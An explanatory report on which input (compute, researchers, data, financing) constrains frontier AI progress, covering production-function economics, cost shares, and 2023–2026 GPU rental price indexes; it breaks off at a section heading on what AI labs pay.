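# What prices, utilization and spending reveal about the scarce input in frontier AI progress

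## What does it mean for an input to bind AI progress?

The binding input in AI progress is the one, such as computing power or research staff, on which an extra dollar would raise progress most. Frontier AI progress means improvement in the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They combine researchers, computing power ("compute") and data, and pay for them with money from customers and investors. If one input is plentiful relative to the others, buying more of it does little. The labs publish few figures about their own shortages, so economists and analysts look for signs of them in chip rents, researchers' pay and company spending. Interpreting these signs requires a precise definition of scarcity, which comes from the economics of production.

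### The inputs and what they do

Building a model involves research, which finds better methods, and training, which applies those methods to compute and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the inputs the same way. In its framework, researchers, experimental compute and inference compute produce better algorithms, which, together with training compute and data, determine how capable the finished model is.

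Researchers think up methods, design experiments and decide what goes into the next model. Experimental compute is the computing power their experiments use, mostly time on chips called GPUs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list among its uses trial runs at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, and the training of models that a company never releases. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual arithmetic than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

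Training compute goes into the final run, which has two stages, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at compressing the information in text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, then teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining data are large bodies of text, and reinforcement learning data are tasks with gradable results. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining text brings a one-time gain, while companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of data for reinforcement learning.

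Inference compute runs trained models. Labs use it to serve chatbot customers and to have AI systems do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats this compute as a supply of labour, since a lab with more of it can run more automated researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of R&D compute in one week of that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

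Energy and money affect progress through the other inputs. Chips need electricity, so researchers experience a power shortage as a compute shortage. Money buys the other inputs, so a lab that cannot raise it will eventually run short of them all. The three kinds of compute also overlap, because many chips can be used for experiments, training or inference. A lab may be short of compute for experiments only because it is using its chips to serve customers.

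### An example with fixed proportions

Suppose that a lab needs ten GPUs for every researcher, and that neither is of any use without the other. Its progress per year, in arbitrary units, is then

progress = min(GPUs / 10, researchers),

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. Economists call this fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production. With 1,000 GPUs and 80 researchers, progress is 80. The researchers keep 800 GPUs busy, and the other 200 are slack, meaning an amount of an input that adds little or nothing until another input increases.

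The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. An 81st researcher would raise progress by 1, but a 1,001st GPU would not raise it. Researchers therefore bind in the strictest sense, because they are the only input whose increase raises progress.

An input's shadow price is what one more unit is worth to its user, regardless of its market price. If this lab values a unit of progress at $1 million, the shadow price of a researcher is $1 million a year and the shadow price of a GPU is zero, even if other companies would pay thousands of dollars a year for the same chip. Market prices match shadow prices only under certain conditions.

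Now the lab hires 40 more people. The first 20 put the slack GPUs to work, and progress rises from 80 to 100. The next 20 add nothing, because all 1,000 GPUs are already busy. Compute now binds, 20 researchers are slack, and one more GPU is worth $100,000 a year. If the lab had stopped at exactly 100 researchers, it would have had to add researchers and GPUs together, ten GPUs per researcher, to make more progress.

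The binding input can also change while headcount and chips stay the same. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the requirements of the resource-heavy ones double each year. If the lab in the example came to need 20 GPUs per researcher, its 1,000 GPUs would support only 50 of its 80 staff, and its shortage would shift from researchers to chips.

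Fixed proportions can also hold between tasks within a single input, such as research labor. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, considers this case in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. A researcher might spend half the day writing code and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportion to produce anything. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and output would double, which is the most that faster coding could achieve.

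### Why a bottleneck is usually a matter of degree

Real labs can adjust. A team with few chips can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully, and a lab with few researchers can try more ideas by brute force. The usual way to represent this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

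F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the ratio of the two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising lab will raise its compute per researcher by roughly 10% times σ.

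As σ approaches 0, the function approaches fixed proportions. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one puts a ceiling on the progress the other can produce. At exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form, which has diminishing returns to each input but no ceiling. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and increasing either one alone can sustain progress.

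The example fits this function if K is measured in tens of GPUs and the two inputs have equal weight. With the number of GPUs fixed at 1,000, progress is as follows.

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| 120 | 100 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |

At σ = 0.5 and 80 researchers, one more researcher adds about 0.62 units of progress and ten more GPUs add about 0.40. More of either input would speed up progress, so the binding input is the one that adds more progress per dollar. Researchers bind if one costs less than about 1.6 times as much as ten GPUs, and compute binds if one costs more than that, even though the technology is the same.

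The value of σ hardly matters near a balanced mix of inputs. Forty extra hires have almost the same effect at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 2, and the results diverge only when one input far outgrows the other, so σ is hard to estimate from ordinary experience. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects on similar grounds to borrowing σ from other industries, where estimates often rest on labour-to-capital ratios that vary only about twofold. Automated research could change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and small differences in σ would then have very large effects. Starting from a balanced mix with compute fixed, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of progress at σ = 0.5, but could multiply it by 32 at σ = 0.83. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they specify the model.

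METR (2026) illustrates what partial substitution might mean in practice. Its analysis of Anthropic includes a guess, not based on any experiment, that overall research and development would run twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The overall speedup is smaller because compute would not have grown along with researchers' productivity.

Whether compute binds also depends on the unit used to measure it. In a second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its frontier models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. If research compute triples while training compute grows fivefold, the lab can run 40% fewer of these experiments, and its researchers face a worsening shortage even as the lab gains chips. Forethought doubts that these large experiments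 are essential. The number that the world could run fell considerably over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow, so researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments.

### Laboratories and the industry, months and years

A shortage at one lab need not be a shortage for the industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied labs together probably had less than half. A lab that needs chips can therefore outbid another user for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. The owner, SpaceX, also rents capacity to Google,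 according to a later Epoch AI survey of chip users. These deals relieve the tenant's shortage without adding to the world's stock of chips, much as hiring a researcher from a rival relieves one lab's shortage without adding to the supply of researchers.

As leading labs' share of world compute rises, they have less room to grow faster than the total supply. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20% of world compute and expand a third faster than the total would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total supply.

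Ideas spread more easily than chips, so a lack of compute may hold back followers at a time when leaders mainly need new ideas. Epoch AI argues that even if a company with little compute could copy a leading model's methods on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime.

Which input binds depends just as much on the time span. Within a month, a lab can do little except reallocate its existing chips. Within several months, it can bring new ones into service. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and revenue in May 2025, and of only weeks by the end of that year. Over five years, companies can build power plants and chip factories and train more researchers, so the question is whether they can pay for it all.

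Whether financing binds AI progress can depend on the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth, even though the largest labs are planning projects far beyond their current profits. Epoch AI's study of compute shares suggests that financing could become an obstacle later. Once the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their supply every year would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

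Substitution also becomes easier with time. Forethought cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of workers at first has to share a fixed stock of equipment, but firms later invent processes that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. On this view, σ is low over a year and close to 1 over decades. Forethought adds that fast-working AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks, so a compute bottleneck would be brief. This is conjecture, since no lab has yet had such a workforce.

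### What happens when the binding input changes

Relieving one constraint puts the slack in the other inputs to use, so the size of the gain depends on how much slack had built up. The lab in the example gained 25% from 20 hires without buying any GPUs, then gained nothing from the next 20. An outsider who extrapolated from either group of hires would have badly misjudged the effect of the other.

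Unused ideas can be slack too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. While T is below A, better algorithms don't increase capability, but doubling compute can quadruple it because the extra compute also makes previously unused algorithms useful. Once T exceeds A, doubling compute only doubles capability. They chose this form because of evidence that past algorithmic gains worked best at large scale, though they note that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing.

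Relieving a constraint can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, training might consist of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, with AI good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the compute that process needs tenfold, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold cut raises this to 1.98, but it cannot pass 2 until someone improves the other process.

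Automating research would ease a shortage of researchers, and it is the form of relief that attracts the most attention. Tadepalli models it with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips. If AI can perform a share α of research tasks, even unlimited inference compute cannot raise research capacity above (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the humans achieve alone, where σ here measures substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do nine-tenths. More capable models raise the ceiling, and more efficient models bring a lab closer to it with the chips it has. Progress becomes self-reinforcing only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental and training compute,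 so a shortage of either could still halt the acceleration.

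## When does a price or a spending share reveal the scarce input?

Outsiders cannot observe how much faster a lab would progress with one more researcher or GPU, but they can sometimes find out what it pays for them. They can infer something about productivity from these payments if the lab minimises its costs by choosing the cheapest mix of inputs that will produce a given amount of research. This argument is standard in production economics, but several of the well-known conditions under which it fails are common in the AI industry.

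### Why cost shares equal elasticities

The elasticity of research output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when a lab uses 1% more of that input and the same amount of everything else. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a lab minimises costs, this elasticity equals the input's cost share, which is its fraction of total research spending.

Suppose that another dollar of compute would add more research than another dollar of researchers' time. The lab could move a dollar from salaries to compute and get more research for the same money, so it has not yet found the cheapest mix. At the cheapest mix, every input has the same marginal product per dollar:

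MPᵢ / pᵢ = 1/μ for every input i.

MPᵢ is the input's marginal product, pᵢ is its price, and μ is the cost of producing one more unit of research. Rearranging gives pᵢ = μ × MPᵢ, so a lab that uses an amount Xᵢ of the input spends μ × MPᵢ × Xᵢ on it. Dividing by total spending removes μ and leaves the cost share:

Sᵢ = MPᵢXᵢ / Σⱼ MPⱼXⱼ.

The last step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. By a theorem of Euler's, the sum in the denominator then equals total output R, so

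Sᵢ = MPᵢXᵢ / R,

which is the elasticity.

If a lab minimises costs and spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, 1% more compute would raise its research output by 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for 1% more researchers. An outsider could also use these spending shares to track the lab's research effort over time. If compute grows by 10% and staff by 5%, effort grows by about 8%, the average of the two rates weighted by spending.

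Cunningham and colleagues treat constant returns as a choice of units. Their R is an index of research effort. Researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas become harder to find, but these diminishing returns enter at a later step, where effort produces better algorithms. Without constant returns, cost shares would still give the relative sizes of the elasticities. If doubling both inputs raised output only 1.41-fold, the elasticities in the example would be 0.3 and 0.2.

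The lab also does not need to be doing the right amount of research. Whitfill and Wu separate its long-run decision about how much research, training and customer service to do from its short-run decision about the cheapest way to do the research, and only the short-run decision has to be correct.

### No input binds a lab that can adjust freely

The derivation assumes equal marginal products per dollar, so a lab that meets this condition has no binding input. Compute's 60% share in the example therefore does not make it scarcer than researchers. A 1% increase in compute raises output more than a 1% increase in staff, but it costs proportionally more, and an extra $1 million raises output by 1% whichever input the lab buys.

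Under strict fixed proportions, cost shares don't even equal elasticities. If the lab in the earlier fixed-proportions example has exactly 1,000 GPUs and 100 researchers, 1% more of either input alone adds no output, but 1% less of either cuts output by 1%. Each elasticity is therefore 0 for an increase and 1 for a decrease, while the cost shares depend only on the two prices.

When the industry wants more GPUs than exist, buyers bid up the rent until each wants only as many as it can get. At that rent, an extra dollar spent on GPUs is worth no more to a lab than an extra dollar spent on researchers, so the evidence of a shortage is the change in the rent over time. If sellers hold the price down, the shortage appears as a queue. It can also appear as a gap between the inputs a lab has and those it would choose at current prices.

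The size of such a gap is the input's elasticity divided by its share of spending. If compute has an elasticity of 0.6 but accounts for 30% of spending, another dollar of compute adds twice as much research as the average dollar spent across all inputs. Calculating this ratio requires an estimate of the elasticity that doesn't come from the budget.

METR's analysis of Anthropic cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of R&D is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A cost-minimising lab with this production function would spend 55% of its research budget on staff. If the lab spent most of it on compute, either the guess or the assumption of cost minimisation would be wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because "labour" in the formula means how fast the existing researchers work. Doubling their speed may achieve more than doubling their number would, since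 a larger team duplicates more work.

### How pay and shares change with the mix of inputs

Changes over time are more informative than a single year's budget, provided that one knows how easily the inputs replace each other. In the CES function, compute (K) has a marginal product equal to γ/(1−γ) × (K/L)^(−1/σ) times that of labour (L). A cost-minimising lab sets this ratio equal to the price of compute, r, divided by researchers' pay, w. Two formulas follow:

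w/r = [(1−γ)/γ] × (K/L)^(1/σ)

rK/(wL) = [γ/(1−γ)] × (K/L)^(1−1/σ).

The upper equation gives researchers' pay relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from its logarithmic form. The lower equation gives spending on compute relative to spending on researchers. If compute per researcher doubles, these two ratios change as follows.

| σ | Relative pay of researchers | Compute spending ÷ researcher spending | Compute's share, if initially 50% |
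|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.61 | × 3.1 | × 0.64 | 39% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 50% |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | 59% |

At σ = 0.5, the additional chips are of little use without more people to run experiments on them. Researchers become so valuable relative to compute that compute's share of spending falls, even though the lab has twice as much compute per researcher. At σ = 2, the chips can substitute for much of the work of additional researchers, so researchers' pay rises far less relative to the price of compute, and compute's share grows. A rising compute share can therefore mean compute has become scarcer if the inputs are complements, or more plentiful if they are substitutes.

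Tadepalli's value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Comparable models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, based on the kind of economy-wide estimates that Forethought hesitates to apply to AI research. Tadepalli's simulations allow values from 0 to 0.83.

Spending data alone also cannot distinguish the effect of σ from that of changes in research methods, which alter γ, the weight on compute. Suppose that compute per researcher doubles and the spending ratio rises by 41%. The formula predicts this rise if σ = 2, but also if σ = 0.5 and new methods have raised γ/(1−γ) by a factor of 2.8.

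The same algebra works without prices if the scarce resource is researchers' time. In METR's analysis, Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that coding took half of their time before AI. If σ between coding and other work is 0.5, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast, and coding must now take only 17% of their time. If σ is 2, AI has made coding 4.8 times as fast, and coding takes 83% of their time. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much of their time contributors now spend coding.

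### Separating demand from supply

GPU rents can rise because labs want more compute or because suppliers have less to offer. Price alone can't distinguish these cases, but price and quantity together often can. Suppose that at higher prices buyers rent less and suppliers offer more. If the quantity rented rises along with rents, reduced supply alone can't explain the increase, and if the quantity falls, higher demand alone can't explain it.

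| Price | Quantity | What must have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand increased |
| Up | Down | Supply decreased |
| Down | Up | Supply increased |
| Down | Down | Demand decreased |

If buyers bought more at a higher price, demand must have grown, because with unchanged demand they would have bought less. Supply may also have grown or shrunk.

Compute rents can fall while demand grows rapidly, provided that supply grows faster. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a model of AI's effect on jobs, uses the supply curve X = κp^η for compute, where X is the quantity, p is the price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure and η is the elasticity of supply. If we set η to 1 and add a demand curve, X = D/p, where D is the strength of demand, the market settles at a price of √(D/κ) and a quantity of √(Dκ). Doubling demand raises both by 41%. Doubling the infrastructure also raises the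 quantity by 41%, but lowers the price by 29%. If demand doubles while the infrastructure quadruples, the price falls by 29% and the quantity rises 2.8-fold.

The test needs a consistent unit. A new chip does more arithmetic per hour than an old one, so its hourly rent can be higher even as compute gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore measure the price of compute per unit of arithmetic. The test is also limited because the rental market combines demand from research with demand from chatbot users and every other customer. When price and quantity both rise, demand for compute has increased, but the increase may not come from research.

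### Contracts and queues

Economists have examined the weak points of the cost-share argument most closely in work on markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Much of this work relies on the same cost-minimisation condition. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews why an input's recorded price may differ from the cost that guides a firm's decisions. Adjustment costs, a buyer's power over prices and bargaining can each create this gap.

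Adjustment costs, which a firm incurs when it changes how much of an input it uses, matter a great deal for companies that are growing quickly. *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) shows that these costs affect the ratio of an input's elasticity to its spending share. Suppose each additional researcher costs a lab $1 million in pay and another $500,000 in recruitment and managers' time, which the accounts record elsewhere. The lab will hire only people who add at least $1.5 million worth of research. If payroll is 40% of its recorded spending on researchers and compute, the true elasticity is 0.5 for each, and compute's 60% share overstates its importance.

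Long contracts fix both the amount of an input and its price. A lab that rented GPUs at $2 an hour for three years still records $2 after the market rate reaches $3. If it can sublet the chips, using them for research costs it $3 an hour, since that is the income it gives up. If it cannot sublet them and has more than it needs, their shadow price could be close to zero. Revaluing the contract at the current market rate therefore corrects the recorded price only if the lab can sublet.

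Anthropic's expansion illustrates the delay. In November 2025, when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of associated debt. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The number of chips Anthropic receives under these deals therefore reflects what the company and its lenders expected at the time, and may be too low or too high for the research it now wants to do.

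Queues can reduce an input's share of spending even as the input becomes more important to research. Suppose a lab's elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 0.5, and it would split its budget equally between them at posted prices. If its supplier delivers only half the GPUs per researcher that it wants, compute falls to a third of its spending, while the elasticity of research with respect to compute rises to two-thirds. Another dollar of compute would then add four times as much research as another dollar of researchers' time. An outsider who judged importance by spending share would conclude that compute mattered less than researchers.

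A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, describes demand for AI chips in November 2026 as still exceeding supply. Taken literally, this implies queues, because a high enough price would reduce demand to match supply. But the phrase may just be a loose way of describing high prices, so waiting times and resale premiums would be better evidence of rationing.

### Market power

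The argument holds even if a lab has market power over its customers. A monopolist still wants to produce its output as cheaply as possible, so its choice of inputs still reflects their marginal products. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of privatisation in China, uses this fact to estimate production functions without assuming anything about competition in the companies' product markets.

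But the argument requires shares of cost, not revenue. Fernald and colleagues show that an input's elasticity equals its share of revenue multiplied by the markup, so revenue shares understate elasticities when a company charges more than its marginal cost. They are especially unsuitable for a lab with large losses. In projections Epoch AI took from The Information, Anthropic's 2025 costs were more than twice its revenue, so its inputs' shares of revenue would add up to over 200%.

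Sellers' market power creates another difficulty. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips is far from competitive, because Nvidia controls a huge part of it. A lab that takes Nvidia's price as given still balances chips against researchers at that price, so cost shares remain informative. But the price no longer shows what it would cost to make more chips. Part of it may be economic rent, which is payment above what is needed to keep an input in its present use. A high rent can come from a lack of competitors as well as from a physical shortage.

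When a buyer is large enough to move the market price, an extra unit costs it more than that price. On the supply curve X = κp^η, where η is the elasticity of supply, a sole buyer that wants one more GPU-hour must pay a higher price for all its other GPU-hours too, so the extra hour costs it p × (1 + 1/η). With η = 2, that is 50% more than the market price. No lab is the only buyer of compute, but a lab has the same problem when it recruits a star researcher and then has to raise the pay of existing staff. In both cases the spending share understates how much the buyer values the input.

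Large buyers may not pay the quoted market price. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price (the rate for immediate rental). Google may pay this premium because a large cluster is worth far more to it than the same number of scattered chips. The premium may also cover services or guarantees that spot rentals lack. Either way, valuing Google's compute at the spot price would underestimate what another large block of chips is worth to the company.

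### Spending on customers and inputs without a price

Much of a lab's spending is not for research. Bond and colleagues show that when firms use some of an input to attract customers, the input's total cost is a distorted measure of its role in production. Compute for chatbots poses a similar problem. If $20 million of the $60 million compute bill in the earlier example goes to serving customers, the research budget is $40 million for compute and $40 million for researchers, so compute's share is 50%. Payroll needs a similar adjustment because it includes salespeople and lawyers. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending separates research compute from other compute at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but it has no separate figure for Anthropic's staff.

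Customer demand also affects what research compute is worth. A lab that can move chips between experiments and customers will do so until the last chip is equally valuable in both uses. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent but would earn $5 an hour serving customers, and no more chips are available, an experiment has to be worth at least $5 an hour to justify using that chip. The $2 rent in the lab's contract does not reveal this shortage.

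Some inputs have no price because a lab cannot buy them, such as senior managers' limited attention and the time a training run takes. Another is the existing stock of algorithms, which affects how easily researchers find new ones, as in the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose that managers' attention accounts for half of a total elasticity of 1, and that the lab divides its spending 60–40 between compute and researchers. The elasticities of compute and researchers are then 0.3 and 0.2. Their spending shares still add up to 100%, so the budget doesn't show that managers' attention is the main constraint. The shares do give the correct ratio between the two elasticities, which is enough to compare compute with researchers but not to establish that either is the binding constraint.

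### Mistaken beliefs

A lab chooses its inputs based on how productive it believes they are. If its managers overestimate the value of experiments, they will buy too much compute, and compute's share of spending will exceed its true elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect the lab's beliefs about marginal products, and so are still informative about the true ones. This is reasonable, since few outsiders know more about AI research than the labs do. But the reply does not cover budgets distorted by queues or old contracts, because those budgets do not reflect even the lab's beliefs.

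People who work closely with an input can still misjudge it. In a METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20% on average, partly because they had little practice with the tools. Kwa also suspects that some researchers write more code than their projects need because coding with AI is fun. Labs watch one another, so several may share a mistaken belief that comparing their budgets would not expose.

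Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers directly how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would not depend on contracts, queues or accounting categories. To find the true marginal products, a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues consider such an experiment the ideal source of data but expensive, and propose replacing human researchers with AI labour to lower its cost.

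## What do GPU rental prices show?

GPU rents are the most visible price of AI compute, and for most of 2026 they suggested a worsening shortage. Rents on Nvidia's four-year-old H100 had been falling since 2023, but they rose in 2026 even though much better chips were on the market. Many providers had nothing left to rent. Some rents then fell in November. The implications for research are less clear.

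### Who rents GPUs, and on what terms

The main companies renting out GPUs are hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which mainly rent out GPUs. Online marketplaces gather offers from many owners. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that tracks rental prices and helps arrange rentals, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that in early 2026 some customers were splitting up their rented clusters and subletting the parts.

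SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months include on-demand capacity, which a customer keeps for as long as it pays, and interruptible capacity, which the provider can take back. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years and attract startups and smaller labs. Leading labs mostly sign for four or five years, often for clusters of 24,000 GPUs or more, and negotiate these deals privately.

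On-demand rates are the easiest GPU rental prices to find, but they matter less than contract prices because most of the money goes into longer contracts. They also react slowly to demand. Providers typically leave a rate unchanged for months, so when demand grows, their GPUs fill up before the price jumps. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract price the most sensitive measure of a shortage, because buyers who can't get all the GPUs they want through larger deals turn to one-year contracts.

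### Why the indexes disagree

In early December 2026, published indexes of the hourly rental price of the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92, with the highest 35% above the lowest. The companies that compile these indexes collect different prices and combine them differently.

Ornn, one of these companies, uses the prices of completed rentals, while Silicon Data tracks on-demand rates at neoclouds, among other prices. Platts, the commodity-pricing business of S&P Global, joined them on 1 December. It publishes 16 daily assessments, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). These cover on-demand and interruptible prices for four Nvidia chips, with each price given in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates).

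SemiAnalysis compiles two measures of GPU rental prices. For its one-year H100 price, it surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers every month, reports the middle half of their answers and checks these against actual transactions. Its hourly composite, which also covers the B200, combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers, and gives hyperscalers the most weight. According to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite rejects implausibly large jumps and carries a provider's last price forward for a while if a new one is missing. These rules keep out errors, but they could delay the index's response to sudden market changes.

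Measures of the rental price of the same chip can differ widely even in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. Customers may have negotiated discounts, or the cheapest providers may have done most of the business. The gap is far larger than most monthly price changes, so a chart that switches from one series to another can show a sharp rise or fall that never happened.

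### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record for one chip is SemiAnalysis' history of H100 rents, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
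| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The 2023 shortage looks severe in the composite price, at $6.62, but much milder in the one-year contract price, at around $3. Both prices then fell for two years as more chips came into service. By October 2025, the one-year price had dropped 43%, to a midpoint of $1.70, and the composite had dropped 57%.

The one-year price then rose by 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. Although the market was the tightest it had been in years, the composite barely moved, probably because hyperscalers, which have the most weight in it, seldom change their posted rates.

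Mixing the series would produce the opposite mistake. EconoTimes's October 2026 price of $2.74 is 61% above the one-year price in October 2025, but only about 5% above the midpoint of the on-demand range at that time. The true increase for a typical customer is probably between these figures.

### Why old chips are better evidence

A high rent on a new chip is weak evidence of scarcity. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $6. A customer who can use either will pay at most $2 for the old chip. If Nvidia then releases a chip that does four times the old chip's work and rents for $8, the highest rent has risen by a third, but the same work costs no more than before and the old chip still rents for $2. If the old chip's rent instead rises to $3, the same work has become 50% more expensive.

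GPU rents rose in 2026, even for older hardware. This was a surprise, because before late 2025 most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived, since these do the same work for much less. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, Silicon Data's founder, says that on-demand neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen by 15–20% since January. The A100 is two generations older than the B200, so demand for a single popular chip would not explain the rise.

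The increase in rental prices has other possible explanations. Old and new chips are not perfect substitutes, and SemiAnalysis argues that the H100 still offers the best value for some training work. Labs were also renewing leases on their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. Higher memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans, so part of the increase came from the supply side.

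Supply kept growing, however. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. Customers were therefore renting more compute at higher prices, so demand must have grown.

### Sold-out capacity

Posted rental prices understate the shortage of early 2026, because many providers had no GPUs left at those prices. SemiAnalysis has marked on-demand H100s as sold out since February 2026. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s that spring, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September.

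Providers also rationed GPUs through contract terms. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* (gmays) notes that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers, and sellers could demand bigger prepayments. Hourly rates don't reflect these terms, but a startup that needs GPUs for six months may find a three-year minimum a bigger obstacle than a 20% price rise. By April, some buyers were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure future capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

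Rationing also encourages hoarding. Customers who held on-demand GPUs in early 2026 refused to give them up because they might not have got them back, so some of the "sold out" capacity may have been doing little useful work. Buyers who expect a refusal also tend to ask several providers at once, so counts of demand can include the same request several times. Such double counting probably inflated the brokers' estimate, cited by Contrary Research, that demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1. A better indication came in July, when Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserved blocks of its most powerful Nvidia GPUs by 20%. The newsletter ARPU reports that Amazon cited supply and demand.

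### What AI labs pay

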